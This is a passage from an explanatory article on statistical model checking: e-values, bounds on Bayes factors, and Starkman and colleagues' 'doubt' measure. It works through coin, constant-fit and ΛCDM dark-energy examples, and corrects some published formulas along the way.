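The evidence for independent tosses with an unknown bias is 1/1,627,920, so the Bayes factor for the switching coin over this model is exactly 42. The Bayes factor for the switching coin over a fair coin is 27. If the fair coin, the coin of unknown bias and the switching coin have equal prior probabilities, their posterior probabilities are 3.5%, 2.2% and 94.3%. The fair coin's posterior probability was 61% when only the first two models were considered.

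### How often can a false rival win by luck?

There is a general limit on how often a rival can beat a true model by a large factor. Let p(y) be the probability of a record y under the tested model, and q(y) its probability under a rival. Let A be the set of records for which the rival wins by a factor of at least K, so that q(y) ≥ K p(y). If the tested model is true, the probability of getting one of these records is

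P(A) = Σ p(y) ≤ (1/K) Σ q(y) ≤ 1/K

where both sums run over the records in A. The first inequality is the definition of A, and the second holds because the rival's probabilities can't add up to more than one. A rival fixed before the data can therefore beat a true model by a factor of 42 at most once in 42 experiments on average, however strange the rival is.

The proof requires the tested model to give every record a definite probability. A model of independent tosses with an unknown bias does this once the analyst averages over the uniform prior. If this averaged model is true, the chance that the switching model beats it by a factor of 42 or more is at most 1/42, or 2.4%. The actual chance, found by counting all the records that qualify, is about 0.14%, so the bound is very loose here.

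The 2.4% figure applies when each coin's bias is drawn from the uniform prior, but it isn't guaranteed for each bias separately. The ratio q(y)/p(y) has an average of 1 when biases are drawn from that prior. If every coin is exactly fair, the average is about 2.5, and the general argument gives a weaker limit of 2.5/K.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) restores the guarantee for every bias by dividing by the highest likelihood any independent-toss model can reach. The true bias can't have a higher likelihood, so the new ratio never exceeds the one for the true bias. For the twenty tosses, this lowers the factor from 42 to 10.8, and the guaranteed limit is 9.2%. The paper's own rival uses a different prior and separate chances of switching after heads and after tails, and gives a factor of 6.5.

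Dividing by the highest likelihood is often too cautious. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald, 2025) describes a less cautious choice, which is to use the prior on the tested model's parameters that brings the model's averaged predictions as close as possible to those of a given rival. Where such a prior exists, only a Bayes factor that averages the tested model this way has the guarantee for every parameter value.

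### Bets and compressed files

In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain the limit using a betting game. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each toss at odds that would be fair if the tested model were true. An e-value is the gambler's final wealth, or more generally any non-negative quantity that averages at most one if the tested model is true. Large e-values are evidence against the model, because a gambler can't expect to profit from fair odds.

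A gambler betting against a fair coin can use the switching model to divide the money between "switch" and "no switch" before each toss. The winning part pays double. Over the twenty tosses, the initial £1 grows to £3.10 after the twelfth, falls to £1.43 at the third switch, and reaches £27 after the last. By Ville's inequality, if the coin is fair, the chance of ever reaching £27 is at most 1/27, even if the gambler can stop at any time.

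Unlike p-values, e-values remain valid when researchers decide whether to collect more data based on earlier results. Chugg and colleagues describe researchers who get a p-value of 0.1 from 50 patients and then obtain funds for 30 more. Recalculating the p-value from all 80 patients would be wrong because the decision to continue depended on the first result. With e-values, the researchers could multiply an e-value from the first 50 patients by one from the 30 new patients.

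A data compression code can also supply the rival's probabilities. If L(y) is the length in bits of the code for record y, and a computer can decode the code without ambiguity, then by Kraft's inequality the values of 2^(−L(y)) add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities. A fair-coin record of n tosses has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program that shortens it by k bits produces an e-value of 2ᵏ. Random tosses have a chance of at most 1 in 1,024 of being shortened by ten bits or more. The switching model corresponds to an ideal code of 15.2 bits for the twenty tosses, which saves 4.8 bits and again gives an e-value of 27.

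Boris Ryabko and V. A. Monarev used this method in 2005 to show that ordinary compression programs could substantially shorten the output of standard random number generators. Chugg and colleagues point out that the result is strong evidence against randomness but not evidence that the program describes how the numbers arose.

Chugg and colleagues say that e-values need only one stated hypothesis, but also that every e-value defines an implicit alternative. Critics of testing without an alternative are therefore right that the test has one, though nobody has to believe it or give it a prior probability. A low e-value doesn't support the tested model, since the gambler may just have bet badly.

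### When the rival comes after the data

The proof fails if the analyst chooses the rival after seeing the data, because q is then no longer a single distribution. If the analyst picks the switching rate that best fits each record, the "probabilities" q(y) add up to 6.15 over all possible records, so the limit becomes 6.15/K. The best rate for the twenty tosses, 3/19, beats a fair coin by a factor of 132, but the limit is 4.7%, which is weaker than the 3.7% from the average factor of 27. If the analyst can choose any sure-thing hypothesis, the total is 1,048,576. The chosen hypothesis then always beats a fair coin by that same factor, so the limit is 100% and therefore useless.

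The Bayes factor of 42 has a similar weakness if the analyst thought of switching only after noticing the long runs. The prior over the switching rate accounts for the choice of rate, but not for the choice of switching over other patterns. If the analyst would have been equally ready to propose nine other patterns, the rival fixed in advance should be an equal mixture of all ten. Switching then contributes only 4.2 to the mixture's Bayes factor, and the other nine patterns add whatever they contribute.

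Data can legitimately be used to suggest a rival model if the rival is built from one part of the data and tested on the rest. *Nonparametric goodness of fit via cross-validation Bayes factors* develops this idea for flexible estimates of a distribution. In the coin example, updating the switching rate on the first ten tosses gives a rival that assigns the last ten tosses 19 times the probability that a fair coin does.

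### Recent tests with e-values

Hao and Chan (2026), in *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings*, test a fully specified distribution as observations arrive. They convert each observation to its u value and find the widest gap between the values so far. If the tested model is true, the next value falls in that gap with a probability equal to the gap's width. If the model is wrong, the widest gap tends to lie where observations are scarcer than the model predicts, so they bet against the next value landing there.

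Suppose the gap has a width of 0.2 and the gambler thinks the next value has a probability of 0.1 of landing in it. The gambler's wealth halves if the value lands there and grows by 12.5% if it doesn't. If the tested model is true, wealth is multiplied on average by 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1, as required. The test is strongest when the misfit is local. For broader misfits, Hao and Chan bet on a collection of wide gaps together. In their simulations, the tests did better than versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test corrected for repeated looks.

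Kazlauskaite (2026), in *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems*, bets on patterns in residuals instead. The models in this study are used to infer hidden properties of physical systems, such as an ice stream in a glacier, from measurements. Physical processes can smooth out a model's errors before they reach the measurements, leaving small but patterned residuals. Kazlauskaite divides the starting money equally among 156 bets, one for each combination of 13 smooth patterns and 12 sizes, some positive and some negative. These patterns approximate the smooth curves that Kennedy and O'Hagan's prior favours.

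The total can fall behind the best single bet by a factor of at most 156. In three applications, models passed common checks on the size of their residuals but gave seriously wrong values for the quantities of interest. The bets detected these faults using only part of the data. The exact guarantee requires residuals from data not used to fit the model.

Other recent tests bet on whether predictions are calibrated. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) monitors p-values that should be uniform. It bets on each new p-value using a histogram of the earlier ones, so it doesn't need a rival model at the start. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes Henzi and colleagues' test for predicted probabilities, which learns corrected probabilities from part of the data and bets on them in the rest. For models whose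 likelihood has an unknown constant, *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (2026) replaces the exact ratio with an estimate from simulated data. In an example with counts, the estimates got closer to the true ratio as the number of simulations rose from 10 to 1,000.

### The price of flexibility

No rival model can detect every fault. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a coin whose first toss has a different bias from all the others, which no amount of later data can reveal. They also show that a rival based only on how often consecutive tosses differ can miss an obvious pattern. In the record 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 and so on, a toss differs from the one before about half the time, as it would with a fair coin.

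A more flexible rival can find that pattern by letting each toss depend on the previous two, but it has more chances to estimate. The table compares three rivals with a fair coin, using a uniform prior for every unknown chance:

| Each toss depends on | Unknown chances | Best fit to the real record | Average for the real record | Average for twenty tosses of 0 0 1 1 … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The previous toss, with one switching rate | 1 | 132 | 27 | 0.28 |
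| The previous toss, with separate rates after heads and tails | 2 | 255 | 20 | 0.15 |
| The previous two tosses | 4 | 351 | 6.6 | 291 |

For the real record, the best fit improves with each added chance, but the average factor falls because the prior covers more behaviour that the coin didn't show. The third rival can detect the regular pattern, but it provides only a quarter as much evidence as the first on the real record. An equal mixture of all three would have a factor of 18 for the real record and 97 for the regular one, but it could still miss a pattern that depends on tosses further back.

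## How can the probability of an unknown better model be calculated?

Even a flexible alternative model can only reveal the kinds of misfit that its prior covers. Starkman and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by adding an unknown model, X, to the list of models without specifying its predictions. They estimated only how well a good model would fit the data, and used that estimate as X's evidence. They call the posterior probability of X "doubt".

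### The formula for doubt

Suppose an analyst has N known models, M₁ to M_N. The prior probability of X, or prior doubt, is whatever they leave over:

p(X) = 1 − [p(M₁) + … + p(M_N)]

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior doubt, D, with X included in the denominator:

D = p(X | d) = p(d | X) p(X) / [p(d | X) p(X) + Σ p(d | Mᵢ) p(Mᵢ)]

If p(X) is zero, D is zero whatever the data. Ordinary model comparison makes this assumption by treating its list of models as complete. Starkman and colleagues think that values of p(X) between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹ may often be plausible, but they don't derive this range.

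With a single known model, M, the formula is easier to read as odds:

D / (1 − D) = [p(X) / (1 − p(X))] × [p(d | X) / p(d | M)]

The second factor is an ordinary Bayes factor in favour of X. With several known models of equal prior probability, the average of their evidences replaces p(d | M). Doubt grows (D exceeds p(X)) exactly when X's evidence is higher than this average. Two analysts with different prior doubts will therefore agree on whether the data raised or lowered their doubt, but not on its final level.

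### Estimating the evidence of a model nobody has written down

No model can have a higher evidence than a sure-thing hypothesis, but a benchmark that high would condemn every model that allows for noise. Starkman and colleagues start instead from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a large-sample approximation to a model's evidence:

ln p(d | X) ≈ ln L_max − (k/2) ln n

Here L_max is the likelihood at X's best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of data points. The second term is the cost of averaging the likelihood over a prior. For one parameter, it arises like this:

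1. Near its peak, the likelihood is approximately a normal curve. If one observation determines the parameter with a standard error of s, then n observations determine it with a standard error of s/√n.
2. The BIC assumes a normal prior with a standard deviation of s, so the prior contains about as much information as one observation. It also assumes that the prior is centred on the best-fitting value.
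3. The likelihood is high over only about 1/√n of this prior, so its average is about L_max/√n.

With k parameters, the factor becomes n^(−k/2), whose logarithm is the second term.

The analyst has to guess both k and L_max. Starkman and colleagues set k to 1 in their examples, the same number of parameters as in the models they test. If the errors are normal, −2 ln L_max is the minimised chi-squared, apart from a constant that cancels in the Bayes factor, so guessing L_max means guessing the minimum chi-squared for X.

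One possible guess is the usual rule of one per degree of freedom. In the slides of an August 2008 talk, Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008), in *Including unknown unknowns in Bayesian model selection*, reject this as "too restrictive". A true model does worse than the rule in nearly half of all data sets, so it would often lose to X through bad luck. They chose instead a value that a true model would stay below in a share α of data sets, such as 95%. This value, χ²(α), is the α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n − k degrees of freedom. The estimate is then

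ln p(d | X) = −χ²(α)/2 − (k/2) ln n

Raising α assumes a worse fit for X and so makes it harder to doubt the known models.

### A constant fitted to 100 points

Take 100 measurements, each with an error of 1. The only known model is that they all measure the same constant, θ, with a flat prior from −2 to 2. The prior has a width of 4 and therefore a density of 1/4. Chi-squared at any θ equals its minimum plus 100(θ − θ̂)², where θ̂ is the best-fitting value. If θ̂ is not too close to the edge of the prior, the evidence is

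p(d | M) = ¼ × √(2π/100) × e^(−χ²ₘᵢₙ/2) = 0.0627 e^(−χ²ₘᵢₙ/2)

For X, let k = 1 and α = 0.95. The 95% quantile of chi-squared with 99 degrees of freedom is 123.2, so

p(d | X) = 100^(−1/2) × e^(−123.2/2) = 0.1 e^(−61.6)

The Bayes factor in favour of X is therefore 1.6 × e^((χ²ₘᵢₙ − 123.2)/2). It exceeds one, and doubt grows, once the minimised chi-squared passes 122.3, or 1.24 per degree of freedom. The table shows the posterior doubt for two values of the prior doubt:

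| Minimised chi-squared | Per degree of freedom | Ordinary p-value | Doubt if p(X) = 10⁻⁵ | Doubt if p(X) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 122.3 | 1.24 | 0.056 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| 130 | 1.31 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 0.84 |
| 145.3 | 1.47 | 0.0017 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| 160 | 1.62 | 0.0001 | 0.9994 | practically 1 |

Each extra unit of chi-squared multiplies the odds on X by e^(1/2), or 1.65. An analyst with a prior doubt of 10⁻⁵ needs 23 units above the threshold to reach even odds, while one with a prior doubt of 0.1 needs 4.4.

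The threshold also depends on how many parameters X is assumed to have. If X had five parameters instead of one, doubt would not start to grow until chi-squared passed 136. The data cannot determine which number is right for a model that nobody has proposed.

### False doubt and the tuning of α

Starkman and colleagues call it "false doubt" when doubt grows even though the known model is true. To measure how often this happens, they simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 points each from a line through the origin, y = θx, with θ = 0.1. They fitted the same model to each data set, with a flat prior from −2 to 2 and α = 0.95. Doubt grew in about 14% of the data sets, whether the prior doubt was 10⁻⁵ or 0.1.

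A true model exceeds the 95% quantile in 5% of data sets, and the constant in the previous example is wrongly doubted about that often, in 5.6%. The line is wrongly doubted more often because the data determine its slope very precisely, so nearly all of the flat prior lies where the likelihood is low. Starkman and colleagues don't state their x-values, but x = 1, 2, …, 100 would lower the threshold to about 114, which a true model exceeds in 14% of data sets. Most of the false doubt therefore comes from the width of the prior.

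The statistician David van Dyk shows in *Discussion of "Cosmological Bayesian Model Selection"*, a reply to a paper by Trotta, that widening a parameter's prior can make a model's evidence arbitrarily small, whatever the data. He doesn't discuss doubt, but his point applies to it. If the prior for the constant were 100 times wider, false doubt would rise from 5.6% to 16%, and if it were a million times wider, to about 60%, even though the fit would be the same in every case.

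The remedy of Starkman and colleagues is to tune α by simulation, so that false doubt has a chosen rate, γ:

1. Fit the best known model to the real data and keep its parameter values.
2. Simulate 10,000 data sets from the model with these values.
3. Calculate the change in doubt for each, and adjust α until doubt grows in a share γ of them.

They repeated the procedure 1,000 times and averaged the resulting values of α. Some of their results are:

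| Known model | Data points | α for 1% false doubt | α for 5% | α for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 10 | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.955 |
| Line through the origin | 100 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.747 |
| Line through the origin | 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.586 |
| Constant | 2 | 0.994 | 0.973 | 0.781 |
| Constant | 5 | 0.993 | 0.966 | 0.633 |
| Constant | 10 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.588 |

The tuned α is always higher than 1 − γ. Starkman and colleagues see this as another sign that the probability of the data given a hypothesis differs from the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The real reason is more mundane. They gave the known models wider priors than the one that the BIC assumes for X, and α has to rise to make up for it. For the constant, doubt grows when

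χ²ₘᵢₙ > χ²(α) + ln(2π/W²)

where W is the width of the flat prior. The last term is −0.93 for a width of 4 and zero for a width of 2.51. With a width of 2.51, the tuned α would be exactly 1 − γ, and with a narrower prior it would be lower.

This condition also allows the constant to be calculated without simulations. To get 1% false doubt, the threshold must equal the 99% quantile of the minimised chi-squared, which is 21.67 for ten data points. χ²(α) must then be 22.60, and a table of the chi-squared distribution gives α = 0.993, the same as the simulated value.

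### Doubting the wrong model

In their main demonstration, Starkman and colleagues generated data from the line y = 0.1x but pretended that the constant was the only known model. They tuned α for the constant and started from a prior doubt of 10⁻⁵. Doubt rose immediately, and with five or more data points it was practically 1 in all 1,000 simulated data sets. This held for all three false-doubt rates (1%, 5% and 50%). They call the result "model discovery" because it signals that a better model exists, even though no one has specified it.

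It was an easy test. If the five x-values were 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the true values of y would run from 2 to 10, with errors of only 1. The best-fitting constant would have an average chi-squared of 44 with four degrees of freedom. That corresponds to a p-value of about 6 in a billion, so an ordinary chi-squared test would be enough to reject the constant.

Starkman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that doubt with a tuned α is "more powerful than traditional goodness-of-fit tests". Their example doesn't support this. For a single linear model whose best fit lies well inside its prior, doubt depends on the data only through the minimised chi-squared, and always rises with it. If the analyst tunes α to give 1% false doubt, doubt will grow exactly when the ordinary p-value is below 0.01, whatever the assumed k and the width of the prior. The two tests therefore reject the same data sets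 and have the same power. The paper plots the change in doubt against reduced chi-squared and notes the strong correlation, but it doesn't compare how often the two methods detect a false model.

Doubt differs from a chi-squared test when the data conflict with the prior. Suppose the 100 measurements scatter normally around 5. A constant of 5 fits them well, with a chi-squared near 99, but the prior excludes values above 2. Lowering the constant to 2 adds 100 × 3², or 900, to chi-squared, and doubt rises to nearly 1. Doubt resembles Box's prior predictive check in this respect.

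### What more data can and can't do

Starkman and colleagues argue that doubt about a true model disappears as data accumulate. Their argument uses the gap between the α quantile of chi-squared and its median. With m degrees of freedom, their large-sample formula for the gap is

m × 2√2 × erf⁻¹(2α − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which here converts a probability into a distance on the normal curve. This can't be right, because the standard deviation of chi-squared is √(2m), and the distance between two quantiles grows at the same rate as the standard deviation. The correct formula is

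χ²(α) − χ²(0.5) ≈ 2√m × erf⁻¹(2α − 1)

For α = 0.95, the figures are:

| Degrees of freedom | Actual gap | Corrected formula | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 30 |
| 99 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 326 |
| 999 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 3,286 |

The correction affects the conclusion because the gap and the chance variation in chi-squared both grow as √m. If the gap grew in proportion to m, it would soon far exceed the chance variation, and false doubt would disappear. In a typical data set, doubt about a true model does fall towards zero, as Starkman and colleagues say. But with α fixed at 0.95, the share of data sets with false doubt settles at 5% as the analyst collects more data.

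The false doubt in those data sets also becomes more extreme. With a million data points, chi-squared has a standard deviation of about 1,414, but only 23 units are needed to turn a prior doubt of 10⁻⁵ into even odds. A true model would therefore have nearly a 5% chance of having a doubt above one half, and in most of those cases the doubt would be practically one. To avoid this, the analyst would have to move α closer to one as the data accumulate. But tuning α to a fixed rate of false doubt lowers it as n rises.

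### Is doubt a probability?

Doubt is supposed to give the probability that a better model exists, whereas a chi-squared test doesn't give the probability that a model is false. We can check whether doubt does this by counting false alarms.

Suppose there are 100,000 separate problems like the constant with 100 points and α = 0.95, and that a prior doubt of 10⁻⁵ is exactly right, so the constant is false in one problem and true in the other 99,999. Chance alone will push chi-squared above 145.3, and doubt above one half, in about 170 of the problems where the constant is true. Even if doubt also exceeds one half in the problem where the constant is false, that is only one case among 171. The probability that the constant is false when doubt exceeds one half is therefore at most 0.6%, whereas the formula for doubt gives at least 50%. Tuning α to 1% false doubt cuts the number of false alarms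 to about 17, which is still far too many.

The formula goes wrong because the estimate of X's evidence isn't a probability distribution for the data. It is the same number for every possible set of 100 measurements, so its total over all of them is infinite instead of one. A rival fixed in advance can beat a true model by a factor of K in at most 1/K of data sets, but that limit holds only for probability distributions, so it doesn't apply to X. X beats the true constant by a factor of 100 in 1.6% of data sets, and by a factor of 1,000 in 0.8%.

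When the fit is good, the estimate errs in the opposite direction and makes doubt too low. A chi-squared of 99, the average for a true model, lowers doubt from one in 100,000 to about one in eleven billion. Measurements that agree with the constant can't be such strong evidence against unlisted models, because some of those models would fit the same measurements equally well. Doubt falls this far only because the estimate assumes that X fits as badly as a true model does when the data are unlucky.

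To turn doubt into a real posterior probability, the analyst would have to assign the possible data probabilities under X that add up to one. This requires saying which data X makes likely, which reintroduces the flexible rivals that X was meant to replace. The formula for D is still correct if the analyst has a legitimate Bayes factor, and the growth of doubt is still a reasonable warning if the analyst reads it as a chi-squared test.

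### Several known models

Doubt can also grow when the analyst adds bad models to the list, even if the best model stays the same. The criterion for growth uses the average evidence of the known models, and bad models lower that average. If the analyst adds nine models with negligible evidence to the constant, the average falls to a tenth of the constant's evidence. The threshold then drops from 122.3 to 117.7, and false doubt rises from 5.6% to nearly 10%, unless the analyst tunes α again with the longer list. Starkman and colleagues recommend tuning α on whichever known model currently has the highest evidence.

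March and colleagues added a second condition in their study of the standard model of cosmology. The leading model is genuinely in doubt only if its own probability also falls. Suppose there are four known models and a prior doubt of 1%, so that each known model starts at 24.75%. If the best of them has the same evidence as X and the other three have practically none, doubt rises from 1% to 3.9%, but the probability of the best model also rises, from 24.75% to 96.1%, because the probability lost by the other three is divided between X and the best model.

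The second condition can be much stricter than the first. In the example with nine hopeless models and a prior doubt of 10⁻⁵, doubt grows once chi-squared exceeds 117.7, but the constant's probability falls below its starting value of 10% only once chi-squared exceeds about 145. The second condition also makes the verdict depend on the prior doubt, which the growth criterion alone does not. March and colleagues thought tuning α by simulation would take too much computation with cosmological data, so they replaced the estimate of X's evidence with an upper bound.

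### Patterns the likelihood ignores

Doubt can detect only misfits that lower the evidence of the known models. Doubt about a fair coin is therefore the same for the record with three switches as for twenty heads in a row. The fair-coin model has the same evidence in both cases, and the estimate for X depends only on n, k and α.

Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2009), who invented doubt, acknowledge this limitation in *The Virtues of Frugality*, a proposal for how observers should publish data. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, so once a survey has measured everything it can, nobody can collect new data to test a model that the survey has suggested. They therefore suggest releasing the data in stages. When doubt about the current model passes a critical level, theorists should devise a new one and calculate the doubt about it using only data that played no part in the first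 calculation. They would repeat this until the data or the funding ran out.

This is a sensible use of doubt, because a false alarm does little harm if fresh data are available to test whatever model it inspires. But doubt would not reveal two peculiarities that the 2009 paper describes in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Temperatures at points more than 60 degrees apart in the sky show almost no correlation, and the two broadest patterns of hot and cold areas line up with each other. The usual likelihood for these data is insensitive to both features, so someone had to look for them separately.

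### Testing the evidence without an unknown model

Doubt was meant to help judge a model's performance on an absolute scale, but it has not become the standard method. Trotta's lecture notes, *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017), still treat it as an open question whether Bayesians can find such a scale, and mention doubt as one possible approach.

In *On The Distribution of Bayesian Evidences*, Keeley and Shafieloo (2021) cite the 2008 paper but use neither an unknown model nor a prior doubt. They simulate many data sets from the model they want to test, calculate its evidence for each, and check whether its evidence for the real data falls within the simulated range. If the real value is far too low, they rule the model out. This method keeps the useful part of the tuning procedure but does not try to produce a probability for X. It produces a p-value, with the evidence as the test statistic.

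They tried the method on simulated observations of the kind that cosmologists expected from future surveys. Each data set contained 3,000 supernovae and 58 distances measured from the clustering of galaxies. The models were the standard one, in which the density of dark energy stays constant, and two alternatives in which it changes, known as transitional and emergent dark energy. All three had the same two free parameters. Keeley and Shafieloo simulated 100 data sets from each model and counted how often the evidence of a false model fell beyond the 95% level for that model:

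| True model | Model tested | Detected with all the data | Detected with the 58 distances alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Transitional | 91% | 69% |
| Standard | Emergent | 11% | 11% |
| Transitional | Standard | 85% | 83% |
| Transitional | Emergent | 100% | 100% |
| Emergent | Standard | 12% | 8% |
| Emergent | Transitional | 100% | 100% |

Adding the 3,000 supernovae to the 58 distances hardly helps in most rows, because a small signal can disappear in a large chi-squared. In the fifth row, the most revealing, dark energy is emergent, and a cosmologist who tests only the standard model has a 12% chance of noticing that something is wrong, little better than the 5% rate of false alarms. Yet when Keeley and Shafieloo compared the two models directly, the emergent model had the higher evidence in all 100 data sets.

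## What did the calculation say about the standard model of cosmology?

The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, describes a universe that has been expanding since a hot, dense beginning and contains ordinary matter, cold dark matter and dark energy, which makes the expansion speed up. In ΛCDM, dark energy is a cosmological constant (Λ), so every cubic metre of space holds the same amount of it however much space expands. The model has only six free parameters and fits observations over a huge range of times and distances, but nobody knows what dark energy is.

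Cosmologists describe dark energy by its equation of state, w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is always −1. Dark energy thins out as space expands if w is above −1, and becomes denser if w is below −1. March and colleagues used doubt, the posterior probability of an unlisted better model, to test whether some unknown history of w might describe the data much better than a constant −1.

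### An upper bound instead of an estimate

To calculate an evidence for the unknown model, X, March and colleagues built a stand-in with ten free values of w, set at evenly spaced times from today back to when the universe was 40% of its present size and joined by a smooth curve. The stand-in also has ΛCDM's six parameters, for a total of sixteen. They scored it by its best fit, with no penalty for its flexibility, because a real theory might produce the same curve from very few parameters.

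As with Jaynes's ψ, no prior over the ten values of w can give X a higher evidence than putting all the probability on the best ones. Averaging over the six shared parameters lowers the likelihood of both models. If it lowers both by the same factor, the factor cancels, and the Bayes factor B in favour of X obeys

B ≤ L_max(X) / L_max(ΛCDM) = exp(−Δχ²/2), where Δχ² = χ²(X) − χ²(ΛCDM)

Chi-squared here means −2 times the logarithm of the highest likelihood, so the formula doesn't require normal or independent errors. The formula also works for supernovae, whose tuned error bars make the usual chi-squared rule useless. The stand-in becomes ΛCDM when all ten values are −1, so its best fit can't be worse than ΛCDM's, and the bound is never below one. March and colleagues call the bound absolute, but it is only approximate, because the penalty for the shared parameters may not be exactly the same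 in both models.

Bayes' theorem then gives the change in ΛCDM's own probability:

p(ΛCDM | d) / p(ΛCDM) = 1 / [(1 − p(X))⟨B⟩ + p(X)B]

where ⟨B⟩ is the average Bayes factor of the known models relative to ΛCDM. If p(X)B is well above one, ΛCDM loses most of its probability, however the other known models perform. March and colleagues therefore treat doubt as serious only in that case. With a prior doubt of 1%, B has to be well above 100, so X must lower chi-squared by more than 9.2. With a prior doubt of one in a million, the gain has to exceed 27.6.

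### The result in 2010

March and colleagues used 307 supernovae, five years of measurements of the cosmic microwave background (CMB) by the WMAP satellite, and the clustering of galaxies in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Besides ΛCDM, their list included a model with a free but constant w, one with curved space, and one with both. The ten free values of w lowered chi-squared by only 2.15, so the bound was e^(2.15/2), or 2.93. These are the resulting probabilities:

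| Model | Bayes factor relative to ΛCDM | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | 1 | 24.75% | 53% |
| Constant w | 0.62 | 24.75% | 33% |
| Curved space | 0.08 | 24.75% | 4% |
| Constant w and curved space | 0.07 | 24.75% | 3% |
| X | 2.93 (upper bound) | 1% | 6% |

Doubt and the probability of ΛCDM both rose because the two models with curved space together lost about 42 percentage points of probability, which went to the other models. The odds of X against ΛCDM rose only by the factor of 2.93. With p(X)B at 0.03, doubt was far from serious, and March and colleagues concluded that ΛCDM was still a sufficient description of the data.

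The search program that March and colleagues used explores the bulk of the posterior and tends to miss the exact best fit, so they tested it on a sixteen-dimensional problem with a known answer and added a correction of 0.94 to the gain. The correction makes up almost half of the total gain of 2.15, which is still small for ten extra parameters. They explain that most observations depend on w only through a double integral over time, which smooths out its ups and downs. Most of the changes the stand-in could make therefore had little effect on the predicted observations.

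They then claimed that no other reasonable model could do much better. The calculation supports this only for models that differ from ΛCDM in the history of w. They left out looser descriptions of the data because the loosest is a sure-thing hypothesis.

### A factor of two in the threshold

March and colleagues also worked out how large a gain would make X as probable as ΛCDM. If the prior doubt is fixed at 1%, the answer depends on the length of the list, because a longer list leaves less prior probability for each known model. The required gain falls from 6.4 with four known models to 1.4 with fifty. To avoid this, they set the prior doubt at 1/f of ΛCDM's prior probability. The two posteriors are then equal when

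p(X)B = p(ΛCDM), so B = e^(gain/2) = f, and gain = 2 ln f

The paper gives 4 ln f, which is twice as much:

| f | Published gain | Correct gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 13.8 |

With four known models, ΛCDM starts out about 25 times as probable as X, and 2 ln 25 is 6.4. The paper gives the same figure for this case, which confirms the correction.

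The mistake made ΛCDM look safer than it was. March and colleagues wrote that even with f = 4, the required gain was quite a bit larger than any they had observed. The correct requirement of 2.8 is still larger than any of those gains, but only slightly, since the supernovae and the CMB without the galaxies gave a gain of 2.3 ± 0.3.

### The same sum with newer data

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a different project from the Dark Energy Survey, maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and cosmologists use that distance as a ruler for the expansion. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) compares ΛCDM with a model in which w changes steadily:

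w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. ΛCDM corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

This model has only two extra parameters, but it does nearly as well on these data as a more flexible stand-in. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) describes w with increasingly complicated curves and finds that parameters beyond the second barely improve the fit. It also divides w into bins and measures one combination of the bin values at least twenty times as precisely as any other.

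The next table shows March and colleagues' bound for the DESI results and for a newer set of supernovae called Unite. It also includes ordinary Bayes factors for comparison, which average over the priors of w₀ and wₐ. Most of the Bayes factors come from *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (Ong, Yallup and Handley, 2025), and the Unite figures come from *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Every row includes DESI and the CMB. The doubt figures assume a prior doubt of 1% and ΛCDM as the only known model.

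| Supernovae added | Gain | Upper bound | Doubt from the bound | Bayes factor | Doubt from the Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 518 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.6% |
| Pantheon+ | 10.7 | 211 | 68% | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| Union3 | 17.4 | 6,000 | 98% | 3.9 | 4% |
| Dark Energy Survey, original calibration | 21.0 | 36,000 | 99.7% | 28 | 22% |
| Unite | 12.4 | 493 | 83% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

For an analyst with a prior doubt of 1%, p(X)B is above one in every row, so the bound no longer shows that ΛCDM is good enough. It still does for an analyst with a prior doubt of one in a million, because even a bound of 36,000 keeps the final doubt below 4%.

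The chi-squared rule would not have revealed the problem with ΛCDM, which is that different observations require different parameter values. For DESI's galaxy distances alone, ΛCDM has a chi-squared of 10.2 with 11 degrees of freedom. But the estimated share of matter in the universe is 29.8% ± 0.9% from DESI, 31.7% ± 0.7% from the CMB, and higher still from the older supernova collections. In the full Unite analysis, ΛCDM has a total chi-squared of 3,472. The ordinary scatter in a total of that size is about 80, much larger than the gain of 12.4.

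The result depends as much on the choice of stand-in as on the data. If w is free but constant, the best value for the combined Unite data is −1.002 and the gain is zero. The upper bound would then be exactly one, and an analyst who tried only this stand-in would have found no evidence against ΛCDM.

### Recalibrated supernovae

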